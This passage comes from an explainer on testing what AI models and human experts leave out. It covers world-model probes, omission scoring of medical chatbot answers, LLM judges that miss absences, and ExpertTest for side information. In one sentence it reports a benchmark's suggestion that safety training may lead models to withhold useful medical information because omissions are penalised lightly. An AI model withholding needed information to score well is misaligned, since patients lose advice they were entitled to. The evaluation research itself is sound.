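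Calculated from the paper's own tables, the correlations between the ratio and accuracy across the ten trained and untrained networks are almost exactly the same size as the published ones, but negative, so a higher ratio goes with lower accuracy. Much of this is due to one untrained network, whose nearly random predictions give it a ratio of about 23, while every other network's is below 5. That network was also the worst or almost the worst at all three tasks. The respecting score alone correlates with accuracy in the expected direction, at about 0.5 to 0.8, but ten networks are too few for much confidence.

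Training on games also raised the transformer's accuracy at counting tiles from 75% to 96%, but neither of its scores improved. A low score is therefore a reason to test a model on the task that matters, but it can't replace that test.

### How much depends on design and adaptation

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transformer's failure on orbits partly to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together. In the trained network, a linear probe for position reached an R² of only 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

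Liu and colleagues instead trained small transformers on plain coordinates, with some noise added so that errors would not build up. When a network was given the last 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two, probes could read the force with an R² of 0.999. The network given 100 positions, whose approach was closer to Kepler's, predicted orbits more accurately. Training for accuracy alone may therefore favour a model that has learned less of the underlying physics.

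This is a good explanation of why the original network had trouble, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. The new study simulated one planet at a time around a sun of fixed mass, and it relied on probes. It did not test whether a network would use the force that probes can read from it to learn a new task from a few examples.

The results also depend on how the model is adapted. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformer on 10 examples, it scored 0.862 for respecting boards and 0.363 for distinguishing them. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.578 and 0.853. No setting brought both scores close to 1, so the overall finding holds, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many examples were used.

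The choice of task can affect the result even more. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Training on distance questions about the new cities let the model use them only for distance, while training on angle questions improved its performance on all the other tasks as well. Someone who tested only with distance might therefore have concluded that the model had no map of the cities.

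### Tests on large language models

The networks in these experiments are small and specialised. Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune commercial language models, so they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a smaller test in a prompt. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the other 440. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

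Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models a long random walk from word to neighbouring word. In four open-weight models, the activations came to mirror the grid. The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as "two steps down", and asked them to apply it to a new word. On the smallest grid, the models were right only about 40% of the time. Some were right more than 75% of the time when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

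GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason at length before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models made almost no mistakes once they had the coordinates. Newer models may well do better.

A tester can also ask a language model to write its world model as a program, then compare the program with the true rules. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) used this method to test recent models, including Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol, on simple games. Of 135 programs, 134 ran correctly, but only 28 had exactly the right structure. Most errors added something to the structure rather than leaving something out. This method tests what a model can state on request, which may differ from what it uses when it predicts or what a chatbot includes in an answer unprompted.

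### Applying the test to social categories

Vafa and colleagues tested only physics and games, but their method could also help when the data is about people, because the tester needs to decide only whether two cases are in the same state, not how a model might encode that state.

A hospital could use this test on a model that reads patients' notes. The investigator would first check that the notes mention transport, then sort them by medical need and by whether the patient has transport. The next steps would be to give each combination a random output, fine-tune copies of the model on small samples and compare their predictions for other notes. If the copies tended to give patients with equal need the same output whether or not they had transport, the model would have little tendency to take transport into account. In a test on résumés, the five rewritten versions that Chen and Xiao made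 of each candidate's résumé would supply cases that belong in the same state.

A high score can be a bad result when the structure being tested involves race or ethnicity. If a hiring model easily learns rules that separate equally qualified applicants by ethnicity, a few biased examples may be enough to make it discriminate. Probes can't show whether a model will do this. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a chest X-ray model from which a linear probe read patients' sex, age and race better than radiologists could. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information. Detecting the information is also less certain than single results suggest. When *SHORTKIT-ML* applied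 13 detection methods to X-ray models, three flagged everything. Among patients with the same diagnosis in one large dataset, an average of 3.6 of the other ten methods found a signal of sex.

A bigger obstacle is that a list of Othello moves leads to exactly one board, while people belong to several categories at once and disagree about where the boundaries lie. Suppose an investigator sorts people into two equal groups and puts 10% of them in the wrong one. Then only 82% of the pairs that appear to share a group really do. A model that tracked the true groups perfectly could score no more than about 0.82 when tested against the investigator's labels, and the investigator might mistake the shortfall for a gap in the model's representation.

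The investigator also has to name the category before testing for it. A low score shows that a model does not generalise by the proposed category, but not which category it uses instead. Vafa and colleagues found the grouping by legal moves only because they thought of it and tested it. Probes have the same limitation, as Park acknowledges and Liu and colleagues do too. For a hospital or an employer, the candidate categories have to come from elsewhere, such as the list of things that the people affected say matter.

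## Testing what language models leave out unless asked

A language model may leave out a factor that it can explain well when asked. For example, it can probably explain how lack of transport makes patients miss appointments, but it may never mention transport when asked to advise a patient who has missed three check-ups. A tester who asks only about transport will conclude that nothing is missing, although the patient would receive the advice that leaves it out. To find this kind of gap, a tester has to compare the model's answers when the question mentions the factor and when it doesn't. Unlike a probe, this test needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems.

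### The tree without roots

A model can leave something out by default even when it is able to include it. When Haghighi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, it drew one without roots. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), adding "I'm from Iran" to the request produced stereotypical Iranian patterns and a desert, but still no roots. Roots appeared only after the prompt mentioned that everything in the world is connected.

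The researchers also put 14 questions to four text chatbots: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard. Some questions asked for definitions, such as "What is a human?", and others asked about the assumptions behind the answers. The researchers read the answers with four concerns in mind, which they call orientations.

| Orientation | What it asks about an answer | What the researchers found |
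|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Does it allow for several ways of understanding the subject? | The chatbots treated a human as a biological individual and considered alternatives only when prompted. |
| Groundedness | Does it describe specific traditions or generalised ones? | The chatbots named individual Western schools of thought but often grouped others as "Indigenous" or "African". |
| Liveliness | Does it treat ways of understanding as changing? | GPT-4 and Bard described their outlook as changing with new data, but never described a particular answer as open to change. |
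| Enactment | Does the system do what it is meant to do? | Some definitions of a human were nuanced, but the answers to other questions did not use them. |

Haghighi and colleagues conclude that even when training data contain varied views of the world, those views stay relatively hidden in the outputs. If so, adding more varied data would not by itself change what users see. The tree example fits this explanation. However, the researchers could not inspect the companies' training data, and they asked each chatbot each question only once. If a chatbot offered an alternative view in 20% of its answers, a single try would miss it 80% of the time, while ten tries would all miss it only 11% of the time. The researchers wanted to raise questions and did not present the exercise as an audit. The four chatbots are also long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

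The paper focuses mainly on ontological harm, its term for the often long-term damage that systems do by limiting what people consider possible or let themselves think and talk about. The study did not measure this harm. A picture of a tree without roots does no damage on a birthday card and has no representation gap there. It does have one when someone uses it to decide how close to a water pipe to plant a tree, because the missing roots could mislead them.

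Haghighi and colleagues also examined Generative Agents, an experimental program in which a language model controls 25 characters in a simulated world. The program ranks each character's memories by relevance, recency and importance, and passes only some of them to the model. The model scores importance itself, for example giving eating breakfast a low score and a breakup a high one. A personal assistant with this kind of memory might rank a skipped breakfast so low that the model would not receive it when the user later complained of dizziness.

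### Writing the cases and scoring the answers

A fuller test uses cases in which a factor matters but the text does not mention it. Experts list what a complete answer to each case needs. For the patient with three missed check-ups, the list might include asking how the patient gets to the clinic, since the text does not say that the patient has no car. The test should also contain cases where transport is irrelevant, so that a model cannot pass by mentioning it in every answer.

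The tester then repeats each case with the factor stated, and once more with a direct question about it. The results for 100 answers to each version might look like this:

| Version of the case | Answers that deal with transport |
|---|---|
| Nothing about transport | 8 |
| The patient has no car | 70 |
| A direct question about whether transport could explain the missed visits | 98 |

The model rarely produces the relevant information unprompted (first row), but it can when asked (last row). If the last number were also low, the developers would have to supply the knowledge. The middle row tests whether the model uses a fact once it has it, and in 30 of the 100 answers it did not.

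Scorers should count omissions separately from errors because the two need different fixes. A reminder in the prompt may correct an omission, but it won't help a model that applies the wrong rule.

### Omissions and errors in cancer care

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of scoring to 30 models in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. They used the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose, and showed the models only what doctors had known at each decision. Specialists wrote templates for what a good answer needs, filled them in for each patient with a model's help, and reviewed the resulting 17,688 criteria. Most criteria score 1 if the answer meets them, 0.5 if it partly meets them, 0 if it omits them and −0.5 if it gets them wrong. An answer that meets three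 of four such criteria scores 75 out of 100 if it omits the fourth and 62.5 if it gets the fourth wrong.

The table shows what share of the required decisions the models omitted or got wrong at each stage of care.

| Stage of care | Omitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before diagnosis | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging (how far the cancer has spread) | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
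| Side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

Before diagnosis, models often proposed scans and a biopsy but left out hepatitis B screening or baseline hearing and dental checks. Almost all the tests they did propose were correct, so a doctor who checked only those would have missed the omissions. In staging, the models nearly always gave an answer but got about half of the required decisions wrong. Across all stages and types of criteria, omissions outnumbered errors in 29 of the 30 models. GPT-5.1 left out the fewest items (5.2%), and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a small medical model, left out the most (42.5%).

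Zhang and colleagues also varied the request while keeping the records and the criteria the same. In the broad version, they asked the model to assess the patient's condition and decide the next step. In the focused version, they named the task, such as determining the stage, and in the most detailed version they listed everything the answer should cover. All 30 models scored lower on decision quality with the broad request than with the focused one, by a median of 10.5 points. In one case, the answer to the broad request left out a biopsy, a search for distant spread and routine blood tests, all of which the answer to the focused request included.

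This is good evidence that some omissions do not come from missing knowledge. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because someone who asks for the next step may not want a full list of tests, and the criteria penalise even a reasonable short answer.

Listing everything in the request brought a smaller gain, with a median of 2.2 points, and made the answers of 28 of the 30 models less faithful to the records. One answer stated that a patient had an inflamed oesophagus, which nobody had confirmed, and recommended interrupting radiotherapy. A hospital that adds a reminder about transport to every prompt should check whether the model starts reporting transport problems that aren't in the records.

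### Why scorers need the list first

Zhang and colleagues had a language model score the answers. It agreed with three clinicians on 80% of the ratings, close to the 84% agreement among the clinicians. A model is a much worse judge when it has to detect omissions on its own.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested language models as judges of medical consultation notes. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and gave the judges the transcript of the consultation. When one note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the correct note in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's setup. When one note was missing a fact, they scored it lower in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would achieve 50%. Better wording and repeated votes did not produce a usable detector of missing facts.

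The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most omissions. One version flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, about the same as for other errors. Experts should therefore write their list before they read any answers, because reading a fluent answer won't remind them of what is missing.

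The score must also reflect how much each item matters. A simple count gives 95% to an answer that covers 19 of 20 items but leaves out the advice to call an ambulance. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that models tend to cover low-stakes items while missing urgent ones, and recommends capping the whole score when an answer has a dangerous omission.

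*IatroBench* (2026) weights omissions by urgency. It cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which omissions made up 76.6% of the clinical errors that 31 models made on 100 real cases. It suggests that safety training could cause omissions, because a model scores better by withholding information if the training penalises dangerous statements heavily and omissions hardly at all. Scoring rules can also penalise omissions too lightly. Physicians who applied *IatroBench*'s own rules did this, as did the model judge, because the rules limit the penalty for any refusal that refers the user to practical help.

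### Social circumstances in women's health advice

In *WHBench*, Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) tested whether models bring up social determinants of health, such as income, insurance and barriers to care. They wrote 47 cases on women's health and had 22 models answer each one three times. Clinicians supplied reference answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers on 23 criteria, including whether an answer takes account of social determinants and whether it avoids biased language.

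Depending on the model, 0.7% to 19.1% of answers met the first criterion, and 78.0% to 92.9% met the second. One would expect this pattern from training that penalises offensive statements more than omissions, because an answer that never mentions the patient's circumstances is unlikely to say anything biased about them.

The first criterion also has little effect on the total score. Meeting it adds 3 points and missing it subtracts 2, on a scale that covers 150 points, so the difference is about 3 percentage points. An answer that omitted social determinants could still score almost 97%. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 72.1%.

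The low rates overstate the problem, however, because only four of the 47 cases were about health equity. One of the four was about racial differences in fibroids. The other 43 included questions about the diagnostic criteria of a hormonal disorder and how vaginal pH changes with age. The published percentages match a total of 141 answers per model, three for each case, so the criterion seems to have applied to every case. A model that raised social determinants in all of its answers to the four equity cases and in no others would have scored 8.5%. Maurya and colleagues do not report how their experts' own answers, which averaged 94 words, would have scored.

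The instructions probably lowered the rates too, because they restricted the models to the information provided and ruled out clarifying questions. A model could not ask whether a patient could afford a treatment, though it could still have mentioned that cost might be an obstacle.

The scoring is another weak point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own answers along with the others, although it did not know which model had written them. On the two equity criteria, it agreed with a second judge, GPT-5.4, 91.7% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.153. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

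κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply that the judges would have agreed about 90% of the time by chance, because nearly all answers got the same verdict. The judges therefore agreed that models rarely raise social determinants, but often disagreed about which answers did. This makes the overall pattern more reliable than the differences between models.

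Newer models have replaced the ones Maurya and colleagues tested in March 2026. Zhang and colleagues' results from October suggest that omissions remain common but vary greatly between models. Their criteria are mostly medical, so the results do not show whether newer models raise social circumstances more often.

### Appropriate advice and initiative

A study in Kenya seems to point the other way. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. In each consultation, the clinician had pressed a button to send the patient's notes to GPT-4o and get advice. The physicians judged whether this advice suited the patient's culture, social and economic position, and the resources available. They found a problem in only seven cases, or 0.5%.

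But in 1,153 cases, or 78%, the physicians answered that the notes described no constraint requiring an adapted response, so those ratings reflect the notes more than the model. Of the other 316 answers, 309 were fully adapted to the patient's context. This is a good result, but it only shows how the model handled constraints that somebody had already written down.

Suppose the model tells a patient to come back in a week for a blood test, but the patient has no way of getting to the clinic and the notes do not mention it. A physician rating whether the advice is appropriate will find no conflict with the notes. A physician rating initiative, as in *WHBench*, will mark the answer down because the model did not ask about transport. The same answer can pass one test and fail the other, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

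The Kenyan physicians did rate the model's initiative on medical matters. They found that it offered new diagnostic ideas in 94% of cases and new suggestions for managing the illness in 99%. The clinics had requested both in their prompt, along with any gaps in the patient's history and examination. Adding a question about whether the patient could afford and reach the recommended care might have produced similar initiative on social matters, but the study did not test this. It also covered only one older model in a relatively well-equipped private network.

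Ratings of whether advice is appropriate can change a lot when the rater has more information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. A language model scored the safety of ChatGPT's answers twice, first with only the recent messages and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. Without the profile, the model rated about one in five conversations high-risk. With it, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe no longer did. Fitness advice went from among the safest to among the riskiest, because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can harm someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder.

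The judge may have become stricter once it had a list of a person's vulnerabilities, which would explain part of this increase. ChatGPT may also not have had access to all the earlier conversations, in which case better memory would help more than better initiative. Still, the study shows that a rater who has only the current conversation will miss many omissions, and the physicians in Kenya had only the patient's record.

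A model may also assume facts about a patient that it has not been given. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) instructed six models not to infer anything unobserved about a patient's state, but to ask for clarification or describe the possibilities. Across 171 questions, an average of 47.5% of answers still contained an error. Such instructions are evidently not enough if a model fails to recognise that it lacks a fact.

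### When the model has the fact but hardly uses it

Telling a model about the missing factor does not guarantee a better answer. *CL-bench Life* (2026) found that models given everyday material, such as group conversations, failed more often by misinterpreting it than by ignoring it.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether models act on what patients say they want. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, recommended treatment in one cancer case and one heart case. Basu added statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life" and had the models rate how aggressive their recommendations were, from 1 to 5. The models reported taking the patient's values into account every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the 4-point maximum. The paper also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which does not match its own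 index.

The shifts are modest, partly because of how Basu measured them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet started at 2, so a patient who wanted gentler treatment could lower its rating by 1 point at most. Some statements were about things like personal autonomy, which don't necessarily call for more or less aggressive treatment. Statements about risk and quality of life shifted ratings more, by 31% and 28% of the scale. Basu used only two cases, collected one answer to each prompt and relied on the models' own ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

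The difference between acknowledging a value and acting on it still matters for scoring. Every answer in this study would pass a checklist that only required mentioning the patient's wishes. A better test compares the recommendations with and without the stated wish. Prompting for more acknowledgement may not help either. When Basu required GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering, its average shift fell slightly, from 17% to 15% of the scale. Having it score each treatment against those values raised the shift to 23%, but neither change was statistically significant.

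### How the telling changes the answer

The effect of a stated fact can also depend on who seems to be speaking. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell the cases in 1,000 medical exam questions as a clinician would, as a patient under financial strain would, and as a patient who speaks of family and tradition and uses metaphors would. A separate check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts. Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the questions. They were right 63.5% of the time with the clinician's version, 54.6% with the financial one and 53.1% with the cultural one, so the patients' versions led to 26% more wrong answers.

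In one case, the clinical version reported no hallucinations, and eight of 11 models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease, a form of dementia. In the cultural version, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of 11 models then chose Lewy body dementia, apparently mistaking the patient's denial for a report of visual hallucinations, a typical symptom of that disease.

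The patients' versions were more than twice as long and often contained extra details, such as home remedies, so tone may not be the only cause. Singh and colleagues found about the same difference for shorter and longer retellings, and for those with few additions. In 84 cases, the financial version happened to include the whole original text, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical version. The researchers also generated the patients' versions with settings that made the output more random, and they could not rule this out as a factor.

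In *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, Choudhury and Saha (2026) tested three even smaller models on 300 cases from the same collection. Even in their best setting, the model got 32% of cases right in one version and wrong in another. Larger models than those in either study may be more consistent, but a tester who adds "the patient has no car" to a case should still try several wordings, including a patient's own, because a single wording may give a misleading result.

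Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the difference in accuracy. The models did better when they first rewrote the story as a clinical summary and then answered from the summary alone. This cut the difference by about half, from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points.

This remedy can remove information that matters, because the instructions for the summary told the model to leave out finances, work and family pressure. That does no harm in an exam question whose answer does not depend on them, but a real patient may be skipping medicine to pay the rent. In another version of the test, the models received a structured list of the clinical facts alongside the patient's story, which kept those circumstances in the input. The difference in accuracy then fell less than with the summary, to 6.5 points.

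## Testing whether human experts know something the data do not contain

A doctor who talks with a patient may learn that the patient skips medicine to pay the rent, even if nobody writes it down. Researchers use the term "side information" for facts that the human decision-maker has but the algorithm's inputs do not contain. If experts use side information that predicts the outcome, the inputs have a gap, and an organisation that automates the decision will lose what the experts knew. An investigator has to test for side information because experts don't always have it. The recruiters in Li and colleagues' hiring study, for example, showed no sign of it.

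### Why accuracy is the wrong test

The obvious approach is to compare the expert's accuracy with the algorithm's. But an expert can have useful side information and still predict worse. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an example in which the outcome is

Y = X + U + noise

The algorithm's only input is X, while the expert can observe both X and U. X is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2, U anywhere between −1 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. The algorithm predicts X, which is the best it can do, and its mean squared error is 1.33. The expert notices only whether X and U are positive or negative, and is also inconsistent:

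Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + the expert's own noise

Here sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and the expert's noise also has a variance of 1. This expert's error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's. The best linear rescaling of the judgements only reduces it to 1.92.

A second expert ignores U and answers sign(X) plus noise. This expert's error is also 2.67, so accuracy cannot distinguish the two, but only the first expert's judgements can improve the algorithm's predictions. If the algorithm adds a quarter of Ŷ − sign(X) to its own prediction, where Ŷ is the first expert's judgement, its error falls from 1.33 to 1.21.

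Experts may disagree with an algorithm because they are swayed by things that have nothing to do with the case, so their disagreement is not evidence that they know something the data do not contain. Alur and colleagues cite a study in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost.

### How ExpertTest works

The test that Alur and colleagues propose, ExpertTest, checks whether an expert's judgements still predict the outcome among cases with the same inputs. The null hypothesis is

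H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that for someone who already has X, the expert's judgement contains no further information about the outcome. The test has five steps:

1. Pair up cases with identical or nearly identical inputs, starting with the closest, until there are L pairs.
2. Calculate the error of the expert's real judgements on these cases.
3. Make a copy of the data and flip a coin for each pair. On heads, the two cases exchange judgements, while their inputs and outcomes stay put.
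4. Repeat this until there are K copies, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of copies with a lower error than the real data, and settle ties at random.

This share is effectively the p-value. If it is very small, the real judgements fit the individual cases better than chance would explain, and the investigator rejects the null hypothesis.

Suppose a hospital has ten pairs of patients with identical records. In each pair, the physician admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one turned out to need hospital treatment. If the physician had only the records to go on, the chance of getting any one pair right would be 50%. The chance of getting all ten right would be 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, and the chance of getting eight or more right would be 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. Ten out of ten is strong evidence that the physician used information outside the records, while eight narrowly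 misses the usual 5% level. ExpertTest would give about 3% for eight, because it counts only half of the ties against the expert. The stricter 5.5% figure is safer when there are few pairs.

All ten pairs are informative because the two patients in each pair differ in both outcome and judgement. If the physician had admitted both patients in a pair, swapping the judgements would have changed nothing.

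The coin flips are a fair comparison only if the paired cases really are alike. If one patient looks sicker on paper, a physician who uses only the record will tend to admit that patient, who will also tend to do worse. The test would then report side information where there is none. In the validity theorem, ε is the largest amount by which the correct probability of an exchange differs from one half in any pair. At a significance level of α, the chance of a false positive is at most

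α + (1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ) + 1/(K + 1)

With identical inputs, ε is zero. If ε is 0.01, the middle term is about 10% for ten pairs and 63% for 100.

Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive but means accepting worse matches. In the simulated example with X and U, the test used 100 pairs from 1,000 cases and detected the first expert's side information 94% of the time. In another simulation, with 500 cases, three inputs and an expert who had no side information, pairing every case produced a false positive in every run. Investigators should therefore report how far apart the cases in each pair are. When records have hundreds of columns, there may be too few good matches to run the test.

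### Physicians and gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine characteristics, including two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse and fainting. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

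The researchers treated an admission as a prediction of a bad outcome. A bad outcome meant that the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the physicians with simple rules based on the score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those with a bad outcome | Sent home, of those without one |
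|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score is arguably more accurate than the physicians. With a cut-off of 1, it gets 60% of decisions right, compared with their 55%, and misses only slightly more bad outcomes. But a missed bleed is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, and the physicians did a little better than the one rule that was equally cautious.

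ExpertTest nevertheless found strong evidence of side information. The p-value was 0.061 with 100 pairs, 0.003 with 250, and below 0.001 with 500 or more. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine inputs, 44 pairs were informative, and the physicians were right in 42 of them. No algorithm limited to those nine inputs could have told the patients in these pairs apart. The evidence comes from a small share of the patients because physicians admitted nearly everyone. It shows that physicians could identify some patients who could safely go home, but not how much they knew about the rest.

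### Cases that look alike to a set of models

Exact matches soon run out. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, took 2,893 of the same patients and found 669 different combinations of the nine inputs, most of them shared by only a handful of people. They therefore group patients more coarsely. A group S is algorithmically indistinguishable if, for every model f in some chosen class,

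|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where α is now a small tolerance. The patients in S may have different records, but no model in the class gives clearly higher scores to those who do badly. If a physician's judgements do differ between those patients, the physician can add something to every one of the models.

An analyst can divide all the cases into such groups and predict the outcome within each group from the expert's judgement. The researchers prove that the mean squared error in a group is then lower than that of any of the models by at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. Suppose half of the patients in a group have a bad outcome, and the physician correctly predicts the outcome for 70% of them and 70% of the others. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.1. If α is zero, using the physician's judgement reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.21.

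Unlike ExpertTest with exact matches, this method can give a positive result when experts make better use of the same inputs. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) studied eight algorithms that look for a partly or fully collapsed lung on chest X-rays. On 148 of 500 X-rays, all eight gave a positive answer, so their answers could not separate the patients in this group. Within the group, the answers of three radiologists were more closely related to the correct diagnosis than those of any algorithm. The radiologists also had only the X-ray, so the gap was in what the algorithms had learned, not in their inputs.

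The radiologists' advantage is also smaller than it sounds. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so answering yes for every patient would be right 106 times. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. Each cleared between 8 and 20 of the 42 patients without the condition, but missed between 7 and 29 of those who had it. Whether this is better than always answering yes depends on how the hospital weighs missed cases against false alarms.

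In a second task, people looked at photographs of groups that had tried an escape room and guessed whether each group had escaped. A model that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best-performing set of participants. But people's guesses still predicted success among photographs that the model scored similarly, so they had probably noticed something that the 33 features left out.

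### Deciding when to ask a person

For the bleeding patients, the researchers formed seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide further. A hospital could admit everyone in a group, discharge everyone, or leave the group to its physicians, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy automates only the highest-risk group, which accounts for 7.6% of all decisions, and admits everyone in it. The physicians had also admitted all of these patients, so the results don't change.

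Another policy automates more decisions (86%) and leaves only one group of patients to the physicians. It admits 97.4% of patients with a bad outcome and 53.6% of the others, while the physicians admitted 99.7% and 77.0%. If 420 of every 1,000 patients have a bad outcome, the policy misses about ten more of them than the physicians did and avoids about 136 unnecessary admissions. Guidelines call for catching at least 99% of patients with a bad outcome, so a hospital could hardly adopt it. The policy is also little better than admitting everyone with a score above 2, which requires no judgement from physicians and had rates of 97% and 57% in the full sample. Using the physicians' judgements lowered the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 in the 724 patients that the researchers had held back for testing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians do seem to have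 information that the data do not contain, but these policies do not use it to make clearly better decisions.

Like any other missing fact, an expert's information matters only if it changes a decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measure this with boundary regret, the loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing the expert:

boundary regret = maxₐ E[reward of a | x, h] − E[reward of a₀ | x, h]

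Here x is the model's input, h is the expert's opinion, a₀ is the action the model would choose alone, and a ranges over the available actions. The paper proves that the value of consulting the expert equals the average boundary regret.

Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that a patient needs to be admitted, and a physician's opinion is equally likely to change the estimate to 40% or 80%. If a correct admission and a correct discharge are each worth one point, the hospital should admit patients when the estimate is above 50%, so it would admit this patient without the physician. If the opinion lowers the estimate to 40%, discharging the patient is worth 0.6 points and admitting them 0.4, so changing the decision gains 0.2 points. If the opinion raises the estimate to 80%, the hospital still admits the patient and gains nothing. Consulting the physician is therefore worth 0.1 points on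 average. If a correct admission is instead worth five points, the hospital should admit anyone whose estimate is above one in six, so consulting the physician never changes the decision and is worth nothing.

Shah and colleagues compared ways of choosing which X-rays a radiologist should review, using 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists and five conditions. With equal rewards for the two kinds of correct decision, choosing X-rays by estimated boundary regret added 88 correct decisions if radiologists reviewed 100 of every 1,000 X-rays. Choosing those closest to the model's threshold added 74, choosing those where the radiologist was likely to be most informative added 46, and choosing at random added 39. With unequal rewards, the first two methods performed about equally well.

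Picking the cases closest to the threshold is therefore a good default, and it doesn't require a model of the radiologist. The gains would probably be smaller with a better classifier, since even random reviews corrected many mistakes. Shah and colleagues also treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as correct, which would hide any mistake that most of them shared.

Often the person decides when to hand over to the algorithm. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that books flights. If travellers never let it book business trips, because it lacks their employer's rules, the designer should tune it for personal trips, even if it gets worse at business ones. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best algorithm for working with a person can outperform the best standalone algorithm by an arbitrarily large margin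 when each is paired with a person. Finding that algorithm is computationally hard in general, but in their simulations, repeatedly retuning the agent for the cases people hand over often worked quite well.

This kind of teamwork is easier if people know what the algorithm lacks. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, describes an agency that deliberately gave its algorithm only a family's history and left current concerns to the workers. The study suggests that this division may have helped the workers and the algorithm complement each other. If so, leaving a known gap that a person reliably fills can be better than trying to put everything into the model.

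### When experts change the outcome

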